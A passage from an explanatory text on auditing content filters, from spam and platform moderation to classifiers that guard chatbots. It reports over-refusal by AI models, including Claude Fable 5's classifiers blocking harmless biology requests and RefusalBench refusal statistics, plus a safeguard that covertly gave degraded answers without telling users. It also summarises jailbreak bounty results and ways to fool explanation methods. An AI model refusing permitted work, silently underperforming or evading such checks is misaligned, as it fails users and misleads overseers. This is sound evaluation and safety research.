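An operator with a better classifier can catch more target items or flag fewer harmless ones. Cormack and Lynam calculated what would have happened if SpamAssassin's threshold had minimised the total number of errors. The combined filter would have missed 0.49% of the spam instead of 1.51%, but it would have flagged 1.62% of the good mail instead of 0.07%. Over eight months, X, the recipient, would have had about 400 fewer spam messages to delete but about 140 more good messages in the spam folder. Most people would prefer the original threshold.

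In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar choice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that its automated systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post. They would focus on illegal material and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, Meta would generally wait for someone to report a post before acting.

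Kaplan said this was because the company was removing too much harmless material. It removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and he estimated that one or two in ten of those removals might have been mistakes. That would be a precision of 80% to 90%, far below what email users expect.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. That does not by itself show that precision improved, because a company that removes fewer posts will also make fewer mistakes. If correct removals had also fallen by half, precision would have stayed the same.

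One way to gauge how much the change reduced recall is prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Meta reported little change for most kinds of violation. On Facebook, however, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first increase to a surge of such posts in March, and the second partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Because Meta had both raised its thresholds and stopped searching for many lesser violations, these figures don't isolate the effect of the higher thresholds.

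## Auditing a classifier that cannot be read

Outsiders could not tell from Meta's figures for early 2025 whether its filters had become more precise. Nobody can read a neural classifier's criterion, so an auditor has to use other evidence: random samples of the classifier's decisions, test cases written to provoke errors, explanations of single decisions, and the owner's published documents. None of these makes the classifier legible, but each provides some of the other five properties that make a filter auditable.

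### Sampling what the filter let through

Random samples supply measurability, but recall takes many labels to measure. In the earlier example, with 1,000 missed messages among 990,500 unflagged ones, an auditor needed about 95,000 labels to estimate that share to within a fifth. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which needs fewer labels because it concentrates them where they are most informative:

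1. A second classifier scores every item that the filter let through.
2. The auditor divides the items into groups, called strata, according to their scores.
3. People label a random sample from each stratum.
4. The auditor averages the results, giving each stratum a weight in proportion to its size.

If N is the number of unflagged items, Nₕ the number in stratum h, and qₕ the share of target items found in the sample from that stratum, the estimate is

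q = (N₁/N) × q₁ + (N₂/N) × q₂ + … 

Suppose the second classifier puts 40,500 of the 990,500 messages in a suspicious stratum, which turns out to hold 800 of the 1,000 missed bad messages. The most efficient plan is to label about 10,500 messages from the suspicious stratum and 25,700 from the rest, roughly 36,000 labels instead of 95,000. The labellers would find about 200 bad messages in the suspicious stratum, each representing about four missed messages, and only five or six in the rest, each representing 37.

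The second classifier can be as unreadable as the first without biasing the estimate, because people judge every sampled item and the weights correct for uneven sampling. If it sorts the messages badly, the auditor needs more labels. Nobody knows in advance how best to divide the labels among the strata, so Wei and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample from each stratum first.

They tested the method on their ten-keyword filter. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what it let through. Simple random sampling would take about 2,200 labels to estimate that figure to within a fifth of its value, and the best versions of stratified sampling cut that number by up to half. An auditor with an estimate that close could put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

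The researchers then estimated how many of the personal attacks in six Reddit communities the moderators had removed. They used comments from December 2022, divided the visible ones in each community into eight strata, and labelled 50 from each stratum.

| Community | Share of comments removed | Personal attacks among visible comments | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 0.77% | 7.00% | 9.9% |
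| r/AskReddit | 0.70% | 4.75% | 12.9% |
| r/wow (a video game) | 0.75% | 4.25% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace (gaming computers) | 0.89% | 4.00% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 2.06% | 3.00% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 7.65% | 1.50% | 83.6% |

The recall figures are upper limits. Public records of removed comments are incomplete, so the researchers counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack. But moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten of the comments they removed was a personal attack, their recall was about 34% rather than 84%. The 95% confidence interval for that community, 81% to 86%, reflects only sampling error, not the much larger uncertainty about how many of the removed comments were personal attacks.

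The figures also combine removals by people and by programs, so they don't measure the recall of any automatic filter. Outsiders could sample what Reddit had let through, but they needed Reddit's records of what it had removed, and why, to finish the calculation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act makes platforms publish some of that information. Article 15 requires them to report the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union must report every six months.

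Other articles concern individual decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must tell the user which law or rule it applied, what facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. Article 20 lets users complain and forbids platforms from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. These duties let users contest decisions, at least on paper, but do less to make the decisions traceable. A platform that uses a neural classifier can name the rule it believes a post broke but usually can't say what in the post raised the score.

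The reported error rates may also mean little. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which rate to report, who decides the correct answer, or which posts to count. A platform could measure recall over everything visible on the site or only over posts that users had reported, and could count illegal posts or breaches of its own rules. When they wrote, the European Commission's draft reporting template included an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate" without further guidance. Platforms could therefore choose the measure that made them look best.

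Online platforms, except the smallest, must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. The platforms followed the database's design only in part, and a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. The duty was new, so compliance may have improved since.

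Even complete and consistent records would not be enough to calculate error rates. The database covers only posts that a platform acted on, so it does not show what the filters missed. It also leaves out the text of the posts, so nobody can use it to judge whether a removal was correct.

### Tests written to provoke errors

A random sample shows how often a filter errs, but it may contain few examples of any particular kind of error. An auditor can instead write messages that test one ability at a time. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a hate speech filter, which should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza".

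Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) assembled 3,728 messages into 29 tests for *HateCheck*. They chose the tests by reviewing research and interviewing people from civil society groups. Some tests cover different ways of expressing hatred, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. Others contain harmless messages that share words with hateful ones.

The researchers ran the tests on two neural classifiers of their own and two commercial filters. One of the commercial filters, Perspective, is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. It correctly classified about 90% of the hateful messages but fewer than half of the harmless ones, including less than a fifth of those that quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it. The other commercial filter, SiftNinja, let through 87% of the harmless messages but caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

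The researchers decided how many messages of each kind to include, so these percentages do not measure the filters' recall or false positive rate in use. The tests mainly provide predictability. Anyone who had seen Perspective's results could predict that it would probably flag a post denouncing a racist remark. Tests also help with repairability, because a developer who retrains a classifier to correct one fault can rerun the whole set to see whether the change affected other decisions.

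Tests can reveal only the faults they were written to find. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with more than 36,000 test messages. It left out slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. A filter could pass every test and still delete posts by people using such words about themselves.

Developers can also train a classifier on published tests until it passes, much as the web filter BESS made no errors on the 1,000 domains Haselton had already checked. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found tests of AI models easy to game.

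### A fault in the labels

Some faults are hard to find because the people who label the test data make the same mistake as the classifier. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They then estimated the dialect of each test tweet from its words and compared error rates across dialects. With one collection, the classifier predicted "offensive" for 46% of the tweets in African American English that did not have that label, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

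The labels were part of the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people to judge tweets in African American English and told some participants the writer's likely dialect or race. The participants who were told this were less likely to call the tweets offensive. This suggests that the original labellers had misread some ordinary uses of the dialect as abuse.

An auditor who hired similar labellers without that information would have reproduced many of their errors and underestimated the classifier's false positive rate. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with tests of Perspective. Many toxicity benchmarks use the same labelling scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good result on them shows only that Perspective follows the scheme.

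### The Twitch audit

Testing a filter on a live platform is harder, since an auditor should not post thousands of hateful messages where the public can read them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, surveyed 43 large platforms to find one with a configurable filter, preferably a learned one, that they could test in private. Only Reddit and Twitch qualified. They chose Twitch, a live video site where each channel has a text chat. A channel's owner can switch on AutoMod, a set of machine-learning filters with several levels of strictness.

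The researchers set up channels that nobody else was watching. One program posted messages in the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back. For the main test, they sent more than 107,000 messages from four research datasets.

At the strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages and 12.3% of those about race, ethnicity or religion. In the two collections of implicit hate, where people express contempt without obvious slurs, it flagged 6.8%. AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people, including "All LGBTQ people should live freely".

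To find out why AutoMod missed so much, the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that it had let through. AutoMod then blocked every one. Since the slur was the only change, it must have caused the block. AutoMod was a learned classifier, but in these tests it behaved much like a keyword list. Twitch also reported which fragment of a message had triggered the filter, which made decisions easier to trace than a score alone would have.

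The 22% doesn't measure AutoMod's recall on ordinary Twitch chat, because one of the four collections was designed to fool classifiers and another consisted of synthetic implicit hate. If real chat has more slurs, AutoMod probably catches a larger share there. Some test messages never reached either recording program. Most of them contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that Twitch removed them before they reached AutoMod. The site as a whole therefore probably catches more than AutoMod does.

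The audit also depended on access that Twitch could cut off. Twitch repeatedly banned the test accounts, probably because its anti-fraud systems flagged them as spam, and the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts to finish.

### Explaining a single decision

A person whose message has been blocked wants to know what in that message caused it. Word-attribution methods try to supply this traceability by giving each word a number for its contribution to the score. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. It works as follows:

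1. It makes many copies of the message with random words deleted.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the scores.
3. It finds the weighted sum of words that best reproduces those scores, counting the copies most like the original more heavily.
4. It reports the words with the largest weights.

The weighted sum has the same form as SpamAssassin's points:

score ≈ c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

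Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the copy and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is that word's weight, and c is a constant. SpamAssassin applies the same points to every message, whereas LIME calculates new weights for each message it explains.

Suppose a classifier gives "I will kill you" a score of 0.95. Without "kill" the score is 0.10, without "you" it is 0.40, and without either it is 0.08. If LIME used only these four versions and counted them equally, it would give "kill" a weight of 0.585 and "you" a weight of 0.285. These weights are a reasonable summary, but they imply that "you" adds the same amount whatever the other words are, when it adds 0.55 with "kill" and only 0.02 without it. The weighted sum also gives the full message 0.82 instead of 0.95, because it cannot represent the extra effect of the two words together.

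It is hard to check whether an explanation of a neural classifier's decision is correct, because nobody knows the true reasons for the decision. For *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues therefore altered training texts so that certain artificial words indicated the right label, and trained classifiers that came to rely on those words. A correct explanation should then have ranked those words first. Some of the most popular explanation methods did badly even when the pattern was simple, while a method that other researchers had considered too crude did very well on one common type of model. An auditor therefore can't assume that a widely used method is reliable.

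An owner can also hide what a classifier does from these methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that judged criminal defendants by race. LIME has to run a classifier on altered copies of a case, and these often look unlike any real case. The classifier detected such copies and judged them by an irrelevant feature, so LIME generally reported that feature instead of race. The data were tables of facts about people, but a similar trick might work on text, because a message with random words missing also looks unusual.

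An explanation is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If LIME attributes a block to the word "kill", an auditor can replace the word with "thank", keeping the sentence natural, and see whether the block disappears, as the Twitch researchers did with slurs. This test gives much better evidence than the explanation alone, but the auditor needs permission to run the classifier.

### A model card for a classifier that outsiders cannot test

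Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, so outsiders cannot assemble their own test images for a classifier that detects it and depend on what the developer publishes. In November 2026, OpenAI released such a classifier with a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it performed in tests (OpenAI, 2026). According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had published a model card for this type of classifier before. ROOST, which makes free safety software, was a partner in the launch.

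The card reports recall separately by age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the results by race. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as showing Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times its rate for the other groups. An overall recall figure would have hidden this difference, and no outsider could lawfully have measured it.

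Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the disparity and want it to investigate the cause. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, so the group is not entirely independent of the launch. They caution that the gap matters in practice only if the test images resemble real cases, and that American racial categories are a poor measure of what people look like. The figures are not enough to determine whether the gap comes from too few training examples, differences in the test images or something else.

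Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports another comparison, using images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would find about as many abusive images as its existing tool with 48% fewer flags. A flagged image would then be about 1.9 times as likely to be abusive (1 / 0.52). Precision cannot be calculated from this ratio alone. If 10% of the existing tool's flags were correct, about 19% of the new one's would be, and if 40% were correct, about 77% would be. Recall cannot be calculated either, because both tools could be missing the same images.

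Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that are easy to confuse:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That is its precision at a strict threshold on fal's traffic.
- SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. That is its recall for one type of material.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That is neither precision nor recall, because a company may decide against a ban even when a flag is correct.

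According to ROOST, the card explains why precision in use can differ greatly from precision on a test set. A company where abusive images are rarer than at fal should expect lower precision at the same threshold. Recall does not depend on how common abusive images are, so the results by race may carry over better if the images are similar.

The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and says that nobody has tested the classifier on video. A buyer can use this to decide where people need to review more images. But readers have to trust OpenAI's measurements, and because no rival has published comparable figures, they cannot tell whether another product would do better. The card calls for shared, independent tests. An organisation with lawful access to the images might be able to make these possible. One example is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children,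 which helped OpenAI develop and evaluate the classifier.

### When the owner withdraws the classifier

Perspective shows how much outside testing depends on the owner's cooperation. Jigsaw has offered it free since 2017, letting anyone it approved submit text and get back a score. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and will keep the service active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this type.

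Even while Perspective was available, researchers could not be sure they were testing the same classifier from one month to the next. Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers or a full list of changes. When one team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known comparison. A researcher who did not know about the retraining might have concluded from such a drop that a language model had become safer.

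Jigsaw's early tests showed that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Outsiders could use Perspective's scores to measure biases like this, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that tracing the causes required more information about the training data and the people who labelled it.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections. Researchers can use the archive to check some earlier findings and measure error rates on the labelled texts it contains. From January, however, they will no longer be able to change a word in one of those texts and see how the score changes. They could still do that if Jigsaw released the classifier's weights.

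## Learned filters that guard AI models

Anyone with access to Perspective could send it a sentence and get back a score. The learned classifiers that guard chatbots are harder to study, because an outsider usually sees only whether the chatbot answered.

Such a classifier is separate from the chatbot's own training. An input classifier scores the user's request before the chatbot answers. An output classifier scores the reply, often while the chatbot is still producing it. An exchange classifier scores the request and reply together. If the score is above the threshold, the system may block the request, stop the reply partway through or send the request to a less capable model. Some products also block a fixed list of words, such as the names that ChatGPT would not write.

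A chatbot can also refuse on its own, because its developers trained it to turn down certain requests. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tells developers to expect refusals from the classifiers, the model and checks on the form of the input, so a refusal rate that combines all three does not measure the classifiers alone.

### From a written list to a trained filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), published in February of that year, describes a way to train such a filter from a written policy:

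1. People write a "constitution", a list of principles that says which content to allow and which to forbid. It might allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.
2. Claude uses the constitution to generate a large number of example requests and replies of every kind on the list.
3. The developers vary the examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
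4. They train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, along with a fixed set of harmless requests that a contractor wrote.

The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, explains that the output classifier handles many common jailbreaks, while the input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

A person can read the constitution and any one of the training examples, though there are too many examples to take in. Nobody can read the resulting classifier, and it does not use the constitution as input when it makes a decision, unlike models that are given a written policy each time. The constitution therefore shows what the developers wanted the classifier to learn. If the classifier blocks a mustard recipe, a reader can tell from the constitution that the block was a mistake, but not what caused it.

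This is still better than a classifier trained only on people's labels, where the policy may be implicit in millions of separate judgements. An auditor can compare the classifier's decisions with the written constitution.

### What the first version caught

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and a filter can always resist attacks better by blocking more.

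Anthropic tested an improved version of its classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that it had generated itself. The share of prompts that worked fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone.

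The 95% is recall on a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A public demonstration in February 2025 was a better test of persistence. Over seven days, the 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week.

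### A cheaper filter in two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a successor to the separate input and output classifiers. Some replies look harmless until one reads the request, so the Anthropic researchers replaced the pair with one exchange classifier that reads both together. It used 50% more compute than the older pair.

To reduce the cost, they built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one cost about a third as much per exchange and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the large classifier costs one unit per exchange, the cascade costs

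1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage can afford many false positives because it doesn't refuse anything. A harmless exchange that it flags only gets a second check.

The researchers then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a small classifier that needs even less computation. The probe reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes each token. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns the sum into a probability, exactly as SpamAssassin's perceptron did with the results of tests that people had written. But nobody chose the activations, and they usually have no plain meaning, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from reading the probe's weights, even though the calculation is as simple as the spam filter's.

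The probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. The researchers estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights. They averaged the probe's results over 16 tokens during training to keep one odd token from triggering it. A keyword list lacks this protection because a single match triggers it.

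In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines their results, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they did better than either alone, as the rules and the word classifier did in SpamAssassin.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

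| Design | Computing cost, with the older design at 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final design needs far less compute, about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the older pair. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

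There is weaker evidence that the final design resists attacks better than the older one. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found between three and four, so the difference could be partly luck. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of testing, but experts working outside the reward programme did find some for the two-stage cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

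The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. In the researchers' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final design refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background without affecting users. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused roughly one in 110 of those. Even so, most refusals could be mistakes if real attacks are rare. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, the filter catches 95% of attacks, and its false positive rate is 0.05%. Its precision is then

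(0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.0005) ≈ 1.9%

so about one refusal in 54 would be correct. An operator may accept this to prevent a catastrophe, but the mistakes do not fall evenly on all users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small number of approved organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the subjects Fable's new classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using Fable's answers to train a rival model).

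When one of these classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 was not capable enough to complete the high-risk requests. Rerouting makes false positives less harmful because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so the operator can set a lower threshold for flagging requests.

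Anthropic set the thresholds cautiously and warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05% for the earlier system, which is a share of single requests. If a session has 50 requests and a classifier flags each with an independent probability of 0.1%, it will trigger in

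1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of sessions. The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could expect to meet the filter constantly.

Harmless requests did trigger the filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained of this, that some sessions stopped mid-task, and that the overblocking became a running joke. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These complaints are not enough to estimate how often false positives happened.

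One safeguard made Claude Fable 5 deliberately give less useful answers to some requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. A user who received a poor answer could not tell a block from a mistake by the model, and so had no reason to complain about the safeguard. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the safeguard was described in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected strongly, including some who usually side with the company. Within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, and by 11 June the system card described an ordinary switch to an Opus model.

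Before the launch, more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public reward programme had found no universal jailbreak, although the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Later in June Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, and by 1 July it had restored access with another classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier stops the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This figure measures recall on one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one.

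### Rewriting the constitution

In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to set out allowed harmless uses in more detail, getting comments from experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the older model, by then Opus 5, by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, which have both beneficial and dangerous uses, still went to Opus 5.

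The system's written rules helped with this repair because people could discuss and edit them in ordinary language. But the edits changed the filter only after Anthropic retrained it, and the company then had to test whether the filter had learned the revised rules. By contrast, an administrator could switch off SpamAssassin's faulty date test with one line and know that the other tests would behave as before.

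Anthropic also overblocks on purpose. Its announcement describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very probably harmless. These blocks are false positives if the classifier's target is only dangerous requests, but not if the target includes everything in the margin.

For this reason, Anthropic's reported improvements are hard to interpret. The August announcement says that biology requests going to the older model fell by 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, says that the biology classifiers fire 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. Only the first figure could include dangerous requests that the classifier no longer catches. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no recall figure.

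Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code. Part of this drop came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. A filter set to catch less will flag less, even if it is no better at telling good requests from bad.

### Measuring refusals in biology

To test whether a model refuses the right requests, outsiders can give it the same task at different levels of risk. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 prompts about protein design in 47 sets of three. One set is about designing a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version, the target is an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version, it comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and in the dual-use version, it is a bacterial toxin on a US list of dangerous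 agents.

In May 2026, shortly before Fable 5 came out, the researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models. Three other AI models classified each answer by majority vote. The share of prompts that a model refused outright ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Neither end of that range is necessarily safer or more useful. Suppose one model refuses all 47 dual-use prompts and nothing else, and another refuses a random third of the prompts at every level of risk. Both have a refusal rate of 33%, but the second cannot tell the levels apart at all. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, which is

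J = recall − false positive rate

If the dual-use prompts count as target items and the benign prompts as harmless items, the first model has a J of 1 and the second has a J of 0. A model that refuses everything also has a J of 0.

xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it was only seventh by refusal rate. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, J was 65% lower than for earlier versions, with no improvement in catching dual-use prompts, so the additional refusals must have fallen on less risky ones. Nine of 18 leading models also gave hedged but partly helpful answers to dual-use prompts, and a count of outright refusals misses these. Three models even answered the 15 control prompts that every model should have refused.

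J depends on the researchers' definition of dual use, which they based on official lists of organisms and toxins. A protein that binds to a toxin might serve as an antidote, so some people would want a model to help with the dual-use version of that task. The rankings show which models follow the lists more closely, but that may not be the same as preventing harm.

The study also found indirect signs of a filter outside the model. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API, the interface that programs use to query its models, with a range of 6 to 78 after allowing for the small number of models. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% had the same reason code. When the researchers changed the general instructions that accompany each prompt, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models moved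 by 27 to 87. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how people access the models. A filter largely unaffected by the instructions would produce this pattern, but so might a model with very consistent training.

RefusalBench would need changes before it could measure Fable 5 fairly, because a request passed to an older model still gets an answer. Tests of ability have the same problem. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The article also points out that a score measured with the classifiers on goes out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

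### Finding out about one block

When Fable blocks a request in the app, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. But the cause may be hard to find. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The user can edit the message and try again, or report the block with a feedback button. The help page says these reports help improve the safeguards, but does not say that the user will get a reply or that a person will reconsider the block.

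Developers who use the API learn a little more. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories, including "cyber" and "bio", that a refusal may carry along with a short explanation. The example explanation says only that the request "could enable cyber harm", and sometimes both the category and the explanation are empty. When present, the category tells the developer which classifier caused the block and that the model itself did not refuse. The block is then about as traceable as one by Cyber Patrol, which also gave parents a category.

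A wrong block can also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests in biology and two other categories even when a classifier refuses them before the model has produced any output, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It says that charging discourages large-scale attempts to get past the safeguards. If the developer has set up automatic switching, a block may also cause the system to send the rest of the conversation straight to the older model for about an hour, without trying Fable again.

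An outside researcher gets the same information. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) testing software records the category of each refusal, which may again be empty. The best way for the researcher to find the cause is to change one word and resend the request, but the API returns a decision without a score. If deleting a word lowers the score from far above the threshold to just above it, the researcher sees no change and may wrongly conclude that the word did not matter. Anthropic also keeps all requests to Fable-class models for 30 days by default, and some evaluators withheld their private test questions for that reason.

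The operator knows the classifier's threshold and version, and can rerun a blocked request to get its score. Anthropic says it keeps traffic for 30 days partly to find and reduce false positives. It then deletes nearly all of that traffic, so staff looking into an older complaint may have only the user's description of what happened. For some business customers, Anthropic is introducing a system in which the customer stores the data and, by default, does any human review. This protects the customer's privacy, but Anthropic's staff will see less of what its classifiers block.

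Even with the full request, the score and the constitution, Anthropic's staff cannot name the rule that caused a block, because the classifier does not apply the rules one by one. They can judge which rule the request seems to break, then change parts of the request and see whether the score falls. People outside Anthropic can run the same test, but they learn less from it because they do not have the score.

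## Written policies applied by a language model

Anthropic's classifiers learn from a written constitution but do not receive it when they classify an item. Another kind of filter sends a written policy to a language model with every item, and the model returns a verdict, often with reasons. If the owner edits the policy, the model uses the new text for its next verdict, without retraining.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two such models, together called gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. A gaming forum could use them with a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site with a policy on fake reviews. The filter works in four steps:

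1. The developer writes a policy in plain language.
2. A program sends the model the policy and one item.
3. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then a conclusion.
4. The developer's own system decides what to do with the conclusion.

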